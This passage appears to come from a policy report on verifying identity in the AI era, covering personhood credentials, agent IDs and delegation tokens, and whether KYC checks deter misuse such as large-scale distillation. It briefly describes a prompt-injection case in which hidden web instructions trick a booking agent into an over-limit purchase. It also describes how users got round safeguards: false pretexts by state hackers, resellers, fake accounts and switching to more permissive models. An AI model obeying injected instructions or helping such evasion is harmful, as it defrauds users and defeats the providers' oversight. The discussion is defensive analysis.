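The agency responded with a formal warning, AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), that the plans might break the law. It did not find that they do. The agency doubted that users control the data on their own phones if they can reach it only through the company's app. It also wanted the company to consider whether a method without biometrics would work as well. It could not find the legal basis for the processing in the company's privacy documents. Tools for Humanity postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

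### What possible users think

The regulators judged one biometric system. Ide and Sharma (2025), in a paper also titled *Personhood Credentials*, asked what people would want from such credentials in general. They first reviewed 15 existing systems, including World, BrightID and several government schemes, using documentation, app store reviews and their own attempts to sign up. They then interviewed 23 people online and asked them to sketch their own design while thinking aloud.

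The participants were sceptical, partly because a new technology might carry risks they did not know about. Their willingness to use a credential depended on what data they would have to provide and how much security they expected from a service, such as banking, health or government. Some thought credentials could make things fairer in settings such as online games and paid surveys, where fake accounts take opportunities from real people. Participants also cared whether the issuer was a government or a company, and whether they would enrol in person or remotely.

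Participants suggested expiring credentials, repeated biometric checks, and government supervision of issuers. These measures would make a credential harder to steal or lend, but repeated checks would also collect more data, and supervision would give more influence to the government, the institution some users most want to avoid. The study's 23 interviews help show what worries people, but they are too few to estimate how many would sign up.

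### Renting, lending and coercion

Adler and colleagues name four areas of risk: unequal access, free expression, the power of issuers and services, and attacks and errors. One attack is to pay people for their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to an AI. Similarly, people are already paid a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to stop bots.

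People could rent out their credentials, but allowing only one account per credential can make renting expensive at scale. If a solved CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent, 10,000 of them cost $10. If people charge $20 to lend a credential, 10,000 accounts cost $200,000. That would be too expensive for most spammers, but not for a government that wants to influence an election. The price may also be much lower where people are poor. DL News has reported that hustlers exploited homeless people to game World's scanning stations.

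A service can periodically recheck the user's face, which stops a buyer who has only the phone. On Zoom, one World check lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. Repeated checks do not stop someone who passes one and then hands over the account for money or under threat. Frequent face checks would also make the credential feel more like the identity checks it was supposed to replace.

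A government can deny credentials to dissidents, which would make them look like bots. A dishonest service could also trick users into uploading a government ID by claiming they need it to renew their credential, and good cryptography does not prevent this.

### Who issues credentials and who goes without

An issuer can also cheat by creating credentials for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues propose independent audits and open-source software, but most users could not check either themselves. Having several issuers helps because a service can stop accepting one it distrusts. But if services accept only one or two, users have little choice.

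Credentials also give services more power over their users. Today, someone banned by mistake can usually open another account, but a ban tied to a credential would block new accounts too. Services that rely on credentials therefore need clear rules and a working appeal process.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find one especially hard to obtain or keep. Biometric or social systems could include some people without documents, so a mix of issuers would probably exclude fewer people than a passport check does. But people still need a suitable phone and, for World, an Orb nearby. Adler and colleagues think exclusion is less likely if services require credentials only for extra features, not for basic access.

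### When a voluntary proof becomes expected

An optional credential may become effectively mandatory as more people use it. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 900 belong to people and 100 to bots. If 800 people verify themselves, half of the remaining 200 accounts are bots. If 880 do, 100 of the remaining 120 are bots, so anyone who assumes that an unverified account is a bot will be right 83 per cent of the time. Verification is still voluntary, but other users now have a good reason to ignore the 20 people who have not done it.

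Economists call this unravelling. Adler and colleagues welcome it for AI agents, because it makes unverified agents look suspicious. They acknowledge that others might also discount what people without a credential write, but they do not explain how to get the first effect without the second.

World's product for Zoom could put employees under pressure to get a badge. Everyone on a call can see who has one, and Torpey reports that World offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices. The Kenyan and Philippine authorities thought that free tokens were enough to invalidate consent. An employee whose manager wants the whole team to have badges is under more pressure than a passer-by offered cryptocurrency.

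The law can protect people who refuse to get a personhood credential. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks may not require customers to provide details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account. A similar rule could require employers and essential services to accept another way of proving that one is human. The rule would have to specify that the alternative reveals no more about a person than the credential does. Otherwise, people who refuse an iris scan could have to show a passport instead.

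## The case for registering AI agents and those responsible for them

A personhood credential would show a victim that a real person stood behind an AI agent, but not which person. Supporters of registration want an agent to carry an identifier that can be traced to its owner, like a car's number plate. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that when an agent causes harm, investigators have to work out which system did it and on whose authority.

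The number of agents makes this harder. One person can start hundreds in an afternoon, and each can start others. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical fraudster whose agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents, some of them running at different AI companies. If the telephone company required an ID from each sub-agent that linked to the agent that created it, the police could trace a single call record to the AI company and, with a warrant if necessary, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also ask internet providers to trace network addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

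Accidents may be a better reason for IDs than crime, because the owner of a malfunctioning agent has no reason to hide. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming forums. Each forum can block it, but the agent moves on to the next one. If every forum sees the same ID, they can all report it to the company that runs the agent, which can shut the agent down and tell the owner.

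### What an agent ID contains

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a unique identifier plus "attributes", meaning any other useful information. The identifier refers to one instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session with a single user. The attributes might include the developer's documentation, past incidents, and links to any agents the instance created. Their basic list does not include the user's name, which they would consider adding only where the stakes are high, and perhaps only for government authorities to see.

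Someone could tamper with an agent's ID on its way to a website, invent an ID and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures protect against tampering and forgery. Preventing the misuse of a genuine ID requires a cryptographic link between the ID and what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues do not want investigators to treat IDs as conclusive evidence, because a stolen ID could incriminate an innocent person.

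*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and other co-authors, adds "identity binding", which means establishing who a person or company is and linking them to an agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

### One purchase, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of delegation from user to agent to website. It builds on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. If Maria asks an agent to book a flight from Lisbon to Oslo for at most €300, the chain runs from Maria to the agent to the booking website.

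1. Maria logs in to an identity provider, such as the company that runs her email. The provider issues an ID token, a signed digital record with information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, or the company that runs the agent does so automatically. The agent gets its own token, with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities.
3. Maria signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets limits: one flight, no more than €300, valid until midnight. It can also include an address where websites log what the agent does.
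4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline's website, which verifies them and compares the booking with the limits.
5. The website charges a card that Maria stored there earlier, so the agent never handles the number.

If hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into ordering a €2,900 ticket, the website should refuse the order because the token doesn't allow it. If the agent books the wrong day for €240, the token shows that Maria authorised the agent to buy a ticket, but a court might still have to decide whether she or the agent's developer bears the loss.

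| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | Maria's account details, which agents she has registered and, if the airline asks it to verify a token, that one of them is dealing with the airline |
| Company that runs the agent | Her whole request, and what the agent read and did |
| Airline | Her name, the agent's identifier, what she wants and her spending limit |
| Card company | The amount, the seller and the time |
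| Whoever keeps the agent's log | Every step that a website records there |

The airline needs the passenger's name anyway. Her spending limit is more sensitive, because an airline about to offer a seat for €240 would learn that she would pay €300. The card company could enforce the limit instead, so the airline would not need to see it.

Other purchases don't require a name. If Maria's agent buys an e-book about leaving a violent husband, the shop doesn't need to know who she is, but an ID token could reveal her identity. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative, which let an agent disclose only the facts a seller needs. These can also work without a central provider that sees every transaction, but they need more development before they can handle tasks such as cancelling credentials on a large scale.

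Tracing an agent to the person responsible also depends on how that person was first identified. South and colleagues would accept an ordinary email account as the basis for delegation. If Maria opened hers under an invented name, a cheated seller could trace the agent to an email address but would need the provider's help to get any further.

### Signed requests and payment schemes

Companies have already built parts of this chain. Websites often recognise bots by their network address or by the name a bot gives itself, which anyone can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that bots sign their requests instead. The operator publishes a public key at a web address, and the bot signs each request with the matching secret key. A website that checks the signature can recognise an operator it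 has dealt with before, and can limit or block that operator's bots.

The website does not learn who the operator is. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual could be used for tracking, and recommend keys that represent a role, a company or a bot. Signing is optional, and an operator can abandon one address and start again at another. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

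Visa in effect runs a private register of approved AI agents. It vets each agent before giving it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The merchant then checks the agent's signature. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe further signatures for recognising the customer and taking payment.

According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's payment protocol records the user's consent in a signed "mandate" that includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the order. If a seller raised Maria's fare from €240 to €290 after she had approved it, the hash would no longer match, even though the new price was within her limit. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for agent checkouts.

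A card purchase can already be traced to a person because the bank knows its customer, so registering agents would add little accountability to shopping. It would add more where no account is involved, particularly when agents deal directly with one another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* found no comparable system of authentication for those interactions. But people have good reasons to stay anonymous in some activities that don't involve an account, such as sending a tip to a journalist. The same paper warns that identity binding could hinder whistleblowing and may not suit every use of agents.

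### What governments require

The US standards institute NIST is still gathering views. In February 2026 it published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The draft covers agents with access to an organisation's own systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A bank might use the resulting guidance to find out which employee's agent opened a customer's file. The guidance would be less help in finding out who is responsible for an agent from outside the bank.

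As of April 2026, the United States had no federal law on AI identity, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Singapore's cybersecurity agency has issued guidance under which organisations list trusted agents in their own registers rather than in a national one. The European Union has a register for high-risk AI systems, but it probably leaves out most agents, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

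China has gone furthest toward registering AI agents. In June 2026 it released seven national documents on how agents should connect, including a framework for managing their identities, as Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The documents are guidance for now, but the standards agency plans to make the part on identity codes mandatory after pilot tests, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). Every agent operating in China might then need a code. In October, China's internet registry and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that issues "digital passports" to agents and keeps a tamper-proof log of registrations, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026).

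A code for an agent does not necessarily identify its owner. China has built a separate national system to identify owners, and using it was still voluntary in July, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The system's architect and staff of the institutions that run it helped write the paper.

### Three ways to connect an agent to its owner

| Design | Example | What a victim can do | Who can find the owner |
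|---|---|---|---|
| A label with no owner | Signed web requests | Block the agent or complain to its operator | Nobody from the label alone |
| An owner revealed only on lawful request | China's national system | Ask the authorities to trace the owner | Authorities that can compel two agencies |
| A public register | A proposed US register of "A-corps" | Look up the owner and sue | Anyone |

A label can help identify an agent's owner even if it doesn't name them. If the agent runs on an AI company's servers, its signature leads to that company, and a court can order the company to identify the customer. If somebody runs the agent at home and signs with a key from an anonymous website, the signature may lead no further than that website.

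The Chinese system splits the record linking an agent to its owner between two government bodies. Suppose a user called Li Wei passes a face check run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center only a reference number, say 7731. The center records that 7731 owns a particular agent, and gives the agent a credential that contains neither the name nor the number. To trace the agent to its owner, a legal authority orders the center to provide the number, then orders the ministry to identify its holder. A hacker who broke into only one of the databases could not match names to agents.

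This protects Li Wei well from shops and websites, which never receive his name, but much less from the government. As He and colleagues acknowledge, both agencies belong to the same state and no technical barrier stops an improper request. Owners are not told when they are traced, and no overseer can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check a whole trace. The center can also see that all of 7731's agents belong to one person. According to He and colleagues, the design is defensible only where the tracing authority is credibly constrained. They leave open whether China meets that condition.

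Victims are also worse off, because they cannot find an agent's owner themselves. If an agent cheats a shop out of €240, the shop has to persuade the authorities to trace the owner, and they may decide the sum is too small to justify it.

A public register would solve that problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national register of A-corps, legal entities through which agents would do business. The register would list each A-corp's owners and its management's public keys. A seller could check an agent's signature against it in milliseconds, much as a bank looks up a company before lending to it.

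Letting anyone look up an agent's owner is reasonable when the owner is a business, since company ownership is often public already. It could be dangerous for a private person, because anyone who came across the agent, including a violent former partner, could identify them. A mixed system would avoid much of this danger by listing businesses publicly and keeping individuals' names sealed. The system proposed by He and colleagues already verifies businesses and individuals differently, checking organisations against the government registry that manages their registration data.

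### A record of the owner's errands

An agent that books appointments, answers emails and pays bills leaves a detailed record of its owner's life. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to cookies, the small files that let companies follow people across websites. In the Chinese system, an agent uses the same public identifier everywhere, so services that share records can combine them. If Li Wei's agent keeps booking a dentist for the same family at the same address, those services can identify him without being given his name.

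The number of identity records an agent leaves depends on how often it has to identify itself. Suppose an agent uses 20 services a day and makes 15 requests to each. If it identifies itself once per visit, it leaves 7,300 records a year. If it does so for every request, as China's system requires at services that demand accountability, it leaves 109,500. The longer record makes it easier to establish which action caused a loss, but most of it covers days when nothing went wrong. The signatures also make the records harder for the agent's owner to dispute.

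Shorter-lived identifiers would help keep records of an agent's activity separate. Chan and colleagues' IDs normally change with each new session, and South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life. But a forum that bans an agent needs to recognise it if it returns. Chan and colleagues' links between related agents would help with that, though they would also reconnect some of the records that separate IDs had kept apart.

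### Agents that never register

A fraudster can use an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, or download an open-weight model and run an agent without anyone's permission. Checks on large compute customers would rarely catch this.

Registered agents can also have false owners. He and his colleagues expect criminals to pay or coerce people into lending their identities, as has happened with other real-name systems. Their system verifies each person only once, and that person can then register any number of agents. Tracing an agent registered under a borrowed identity would lead to someone who passed the face check but had nothing to do with the fraud. If the agent acts for nobody, as an escaped AI system might, the borrowed identity would hide that too.

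These objections are serious if registration is meant to catch determined criminals. They matter less when an agent malfunctions or its owner is careless, because such owners have little reason to avoid registering. Number plates are useful even though bank robbers steal them, because most accidents involve ordinary drivers.

Honest people also run their own agents, and a registration system could exclude them. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for issuing agent IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. A hobbyist could get an ID in minutes, but so could a fraudster unless the service also verified applicants' identities.

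### When services refuse unmarked agents

Supporters of registration argue that it can work without controlling what people run at home. Banks, telephone companies and online shops can refuse agents without an ID, and an agent that no service accepts can do little harm. Chan and colleagues think governments could require IDs for some services, such as those that handle large financial transactions.

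The reply works only if a service can recognise an agent. An agent can use an ordinary web browser and look like a customer, and CAPTCHAs do not reliably catch it. Meunier and Major say that an unsigned request does not show whether the sender is a human or a machine. A website determined to exclude unmarked agents may therefore have to ask every visitor to prove they are human. A personhood credential would let visitors do this without giving their names, but if the website asked for passports instead, a rule about machines would lead to identity checks on everyone.

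Refusals can also make registration compulsory in practice, even if most services never ask for it. Suppose booking a trip involves five services, and each has the same independent chance of requiring a registered agent. An unregistered agent can complete the job only if none of them does:

chance of finishing = (1 − share of services that require registration)^5

If 20 per cent of services require registration, the chance that none of five services does is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. If half require it, the chance is about 3 per cent. He and colleagues likewise write that the pressure to register grows as more services demand it.

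Maria can still make the refused booking herself, so the refusal inconveniences her but doesn't stop her trip. This does differ from a legal duty, but less so as people come to depend on agents. A blind user whose agent operates websites for her may have no practical way to book without it.

Chan and colleagues recommend letting agents without IDs keep their access but limiting how fast they can act. This suits the danger because much of the harm comes from volume. A cap of ten calls a day would hardly affect a household's agent but would stop a scam that depends on 10,000. A service has a better reason to insist on knowing the owner when an agent transfers large sums, since one action can do serious damage. But if China makes its identity codes mandatory, agents there may need one even for services that would have accepted them without it.

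## Whether identity checks stop serious misuse

Every scheme for checking AI users' identities assumes that the check stops some people from doing serious harm. A check might deter people who don't want to show a passport, or it might help after misuse by making bans last longer and giving the police a name. Nobody has measured either effect for AI. The closest public debate was about cloud computing, after the US Commerce Department asked for comments on its plan to make cloud companies verify foreign customers.

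### The objections to checking cloud customers

Many of the objections to identity checks appear in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*, a 2023 draft report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the US president. The committee concluded that verifying foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign attackers' abuse of American servers. The attackers who worry investigators most, such as hackers working for governments, are also the most able to pass as Americans. They can instead break into somebody else's server, or rent one abroad from a company that doesn't verify its customers. Several experts told the committee that verification would do more harm than good, partly by increasing demand for stolen identities.

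Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the government to revise or withdraw the order behind the plan. He argued that KYC checks are expensive and do little against abuse at scale, because attackers set up rented servers quickly and soon abandon them. According to figures he cites from the security company CrowdStrike, attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. He also argued that every cloud company would have to build a compliance team, which would cost small firms the most and divert money from detecting attacks.

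In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, ITIF pointed out that cloud companies would have to verify documents from around the world, in many languages, without meeting the customer. It also objected that the government had published little evidence that the plan would work. ITIF expected that the people the government most wanted to catch would be the most likely to evade the check.

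The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) that an identity check would be "a mere inconvenience" to skilled government hackers, and warned that it could create a false sense of security. The institute's longer study, *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), concluded that checks at sign-up would cost a lot without a proportionate reduction in risk.

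All four would rather have companies watch what accounts do. Kelly and Saade describe what careful cloud companies already do. At sign-up, the company compares the customer's network address, location, email domain and payment details, and asks for more information only if these don't match. It rarely pays an outside firm for a full identity check. It then keeps watching accounts, especially new ones and those that have been idle for a long time, and uses each confirmed case of abuse to improve its detection software.

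Kelly and Saade want cloud companies to pool this knowledge through federated learning. Each company would train a detection model on its own customers' records and share what the model has learned, but not the records. They advise against making government agencies permanent members of the group, partly because the public might see the group as a surveillance programme.

The critics have interests of their own. The Chamber's members include cloud companies that would have to pay for the checks, and Microsoft paid for part of Kelly and Saade's study. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but a bigger weakness is that they have no measurements either. NSTAC admitted that it had seen no rigorous study of the options and that the scale of the abuse was poorly documented. One government official told the committee that they had no data on whether KYC would be useful. "Unlikely to decrease"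 is therefore an expert judgement that could be mistaken.

The objections also concern one kind of customer, a hacker who needs a cheap server for an hour or a day. Someone training a leading AI model needs thousands of chips for weeks and cannot abandon them when an investigation starts. ITIF does object that a developer could stay just below a compute threshold, but most of the critics' case is against checks on every cloud account. It is much weaker against Egan and Heim's proposal to check only the largest customers.

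### The argument for traceable customers

In its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, the International Center for Law & Economics argues, by contrast, that law fails when courts and the police cannot find the people who break it. It also thinks cloud companies have too little reason to check customers, because they earn money from anonymous accounts while other people bear the damage. Economists call this an externality, a standard reason for regulation.

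The centre wants a small amount of verification at the start and a continuing duty to re-verify, and would let companies choose the technology. It aims to give investigators what they need in most cases, not all, because nearly all cloud customers obey the law and companies can give the police only limited help.

A check that government hackers can pass may still stop a careless spammer, which is a more modest goal than the one the critics attack. ITIF conceded a similar point in its earlier comments on the same order, *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats*. It saw "some merit" in collecting more information about business customers, because this could make it possible to take spammers and distributors of malicious software to court, but it still thought the practical problems made a requirement unreasonable.

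A name from an identity check is most useful when it is real and belongs to someone the police can reach. A Russian intelligence officer's real name would help analysts but would rarely lead to an arrest.

Checks can also deter people by raising the price of an account. Suppose a scammer earns $8 from each account before the company bans it. If a new account costs him 10 cents, he makes $7.90 on each. If he has to pay someone $20 for a verified account, he loses $12 on each and gives up. The $20 would not deter someone who expects to extort $1 million with a single account.

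A simple document check should therefore be most effective against low-effort abuse that needs many accounts, and least effective against rare attacks with a large reward. This is a problem for AI companies, which cite the rare attacks to justify their strictest checks. Their trusted access programmes partly avoid it by also asking for evidence of professional work.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models from early 2025 struggled with identity checks when they tried to open accounts without human help. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about today's models.

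### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Distillation, or copying a rival's model through its answers, is the best-documented abuse of AI that depends on having many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

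Anthropic found the campaigns without checking identity documents. It saw variations of the same prompt, which might look harmless on its own, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic then used network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, to work out who was behind the campaigns. The metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff, and Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

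The averages show why it helped to look at accounts together:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account

A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach 667 exchanges within a few weeks. Anthropic told two US senators in June that, in a later campaign, people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). Those accounts looked even more ordinary, averaging about 26 exchanges per day each.

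An identity check at sign-up would have made this harder. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it could have turned away anyone who submitted a Chinese document and had no right to use the service. A limit of one account per person would have forced the three developers to find 24,000 people, or as many false identities. Accounts would also have been harder to replace after a ban. Anthropic describes networks that replaced each account it closed with a new one, and one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

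But the extra cost might not have been enough to prevent the misuse. If each verified account had cost $20, the total would have been $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. A scammer could not afford that, but a company that saves months of expensive research by copying a rival probably could.

The developers also often bought access through resellers, so an identity check would have recorded the documents of whoever opened the resellers' accounts, not those of the developers. Lawfare describes a grey market that still sells American models to customers in mainland China despite phone verification, credit card requirements and live face checks.

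An identity check makes no difference if the company is willing to sell to the customer anyway. 台灣產經新聞網 cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal. OpenAI and Google knew who these customers were. Anthropic refuses to sell to such subsidiaries, so the same check would block the sale.

After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. The abuse continued, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. This shows how easily a well-funded customer can change routes, but it isn't a fair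 test of checking everyone, because Anthropic checked only some routes.

People also disagree about whether distillation is serious misuse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic, because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The US government takes Anthropic's side. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of copying models from several American developers since at least late 2024. The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows.

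### What gave other users away

Some reported misuse is more obviously dangerous than copying. In November 2025 Anthropic described hackers, probably working for the Chinese state, who had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Vetting might have helped here, because a trusted access programme requires evidence of the claim the hackers made up.

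Anthropic describes further cases it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The last column of the table is a judgement about what an ordinary document check would have done.

| Case | What gave the user away | Likely effect of a document check |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage against Ukrainian and other governments | Methods and targets that fitted a known group | Small, since a state can supply documents |
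| Data thieves who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks | Carelessness, including an exposed server address | None on the stolen key, which belonged to a real customer |
| A scientist in an unsupported country working on dangerous bird flu | The content of thousands of messages, and signs of the true location | Probably a refusal at sign-up |
| A grant application for research on relatives of smallpox | Logins through servers that banned accounts had also used | A name, but the reseller's and not the scientist's |
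| More than 20 dating apps with AI personas posing as people | Accounts tied to known reseller networks | Higher costs for an operator that used many throwaway accounts |

The dating apps had fooled at least 25,000 people within two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so Claude could not detect the fraud from any one of them. Again, the connections between accounts were more useful for detecting it than any single account.

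These cases are weaker evidence against identity checks than they first appear. Behaviour and technical traces exposed nearly everyone in them, but Anthropic can only describe people it caught, and it caught them through monitoring. Anyone who left when asked for a passport is missing from the list, so the list is little help in estimating how many people the checks deterred.

Without a reliable identity check, a banned user can return under a new name. Anthropic found that a developer in a region it doesn't serve had built a platform giving virologists covert access to Claude. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developer was back within days and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The scientists' own requests ran through a zero-data-retention service, which means the AI company doesn't keep what customers write. Monitoring behaviour works badly under that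 arrangement because there is little left to examine, so knowing who the customer is matters more.

In Anthropic's biology cases, two researchers studied venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and the company's filters mostly let them continue, as it had intended. Anthropic argues that no filter can reliably determine a scientist's intentions from such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The argument about filters is sound, but it doesn't show that vetting would judge these two researchers' intentions any better, since both described their work as therapeutic and took part in official research programmes. Vetting would have excluded them because of their country, without revealing what they intended.

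Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos, a model it restricts to vetted users, although seven Chinese developers attacked the models it sells to everyone. This is some evidence that restricting access helps. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable either, which is open to the public behind strict filters, so the lack of misuse is partly due to filters.

### The cost of watching behaviour

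Monitoring, which the critics present as the better alternative to identity checks, is also a form of surveillance. Kelly and Saade acknowledge a tension between looking for unusual activity and giving customers the privacy they want. A cloud company can often look at traffic and payments without opening a customer's files, but an AI company that wants to recognise an attack usually has to run software over the conversation itself and keep some of it for review. Someone asking about an illness might reasonably prefer to show a passport once and have nobody analyse what she writes, but companies that check passports analyse the conversations as well.

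Monitoring also leads to mistaken bans. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The error rate is unknown because most banned users never appealed. Many of them were probably fraudsters with thousands of accounts, but some may have been ordinary users who gave up.

The three US agencies suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. A customer who is asked for identification at least knows that something is wrong and can try to correct it.

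Anthropic now combines abuse detection with identity checks. When its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Cloud companies already do much the same, according to Kelly and Saade. The International Center for Law & Economics would add a light check for everyone at the start, but its proposed duty to verify again later also fits this approach. The two camps therefore disagree more about whether to identify every customer at the start than about whether to identify suspicious ones.

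### What bank checks prevent

Banks have verified customers for decades, so they ought to provide the best evidence, but the usual estimates are discouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of the criminal money in the financial system, and probably only about 0.2 per cent. Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, calculated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that complying with the rules costs over 100 times as much as authorities recover.

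These figures measure money recovered, not crime prevented. If a drug dealer keeps his cash at home because he is afraid to open an account, authorities recover nothing, but the rules have still made his business harder to run and expand. The figures also omit cases that detectives solved with the help of a bank's customer file. And they cover the entire system of reports, investigations and seizures, so they don't isolate the effect of the identity check. There is no good estimate of how many crimes bank KYC prevents. The low recovery rates do suggest that a great deal of criminal money gets past the checks, even though banks that neglect them face large fines.

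NSTAC looked for data comparing banks with cloud companies but couldn't obtain any. Some people from the financial sector told the committee that even their own KYC checks were of limited use.

The comparison with banks has other problems. ITIF notes that a bank sees the content of its customers' transactions, whereas a cloud company generally can't see what its customers run. An AI developer is more like a bank in this respect, because it receives its customers' prompts. Voci's objection, which applies to both cloud companies and AI developers, is that banking has international standards for identity verification. A customer refused by one bank will probably face a similar check at the next, but a customer refused by one AI company may find another that doesn't verify identity.

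### Moving to a model without checks

In several of Anthropic's cases, users got around a model's safeguards by switching to another model. The virologists' platform sent requests that Claude would refuse to other, more permissive models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's security skills, gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model. Both were responding to filters, but a person who doesn't want to show a passport can also switch models.

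Criminals who rent servers can also avoid identity checks by going through an intermediary. *Bulletproof Defense*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes hosting companies that knowingly serve criminals, increasingly with capacity stolen or leased from legitimate providers. A legitimate provider that checks its direct customer may therefore know the hosting company's name but nothing about the criminals using it.

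Open-weight models are the most complete way to avoid identity checks, because no company monitors the user and there is no account to ban. They trail the leading closed models by some months, so a check can keep a new capability from people who won't identify themselves only until an open-weight model catches up. If the gap were six months, a capability that a company restricted in January would be available in July to anyone with suitable hardware.

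Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can shorten the gap. According to the three US agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic found in its own research that a copied model can become more dangerous in biology or hacking even if the copied conversations contain little about either. If a developer releases such a model openly, a check's failure to stop the copying also shortens the time that every other check remains useful.

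The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. In computer security, early access lets them make lasting repairs. They have fewer quick fixes in biology, where a vaccine factory or a better system for detecting outbreaks takes years to build, so a short delay there mostly postpones the danger.

Not everyone who wants to avoid identity checks will switch to open-weight models, even after those models catch up with closed ones. The best open-weight models need expensive hardware or a rented server, and renting a server raises the same question of whether to verify the customer's identity. A teenager who wants to frighten a school may not bother to switch, but a criminal group or a government will.

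### How many records for each offender stopped

Because nobody knows how many offenders a check stops, it helps to ask how many it would have to stop to be worthwhile. The numbers in this example are invented. Let each person checked create one identity record. Then:

records per offender stopped = people checked ÷ (would-be offenders × share turned away × share who don't succeed elsewhere)

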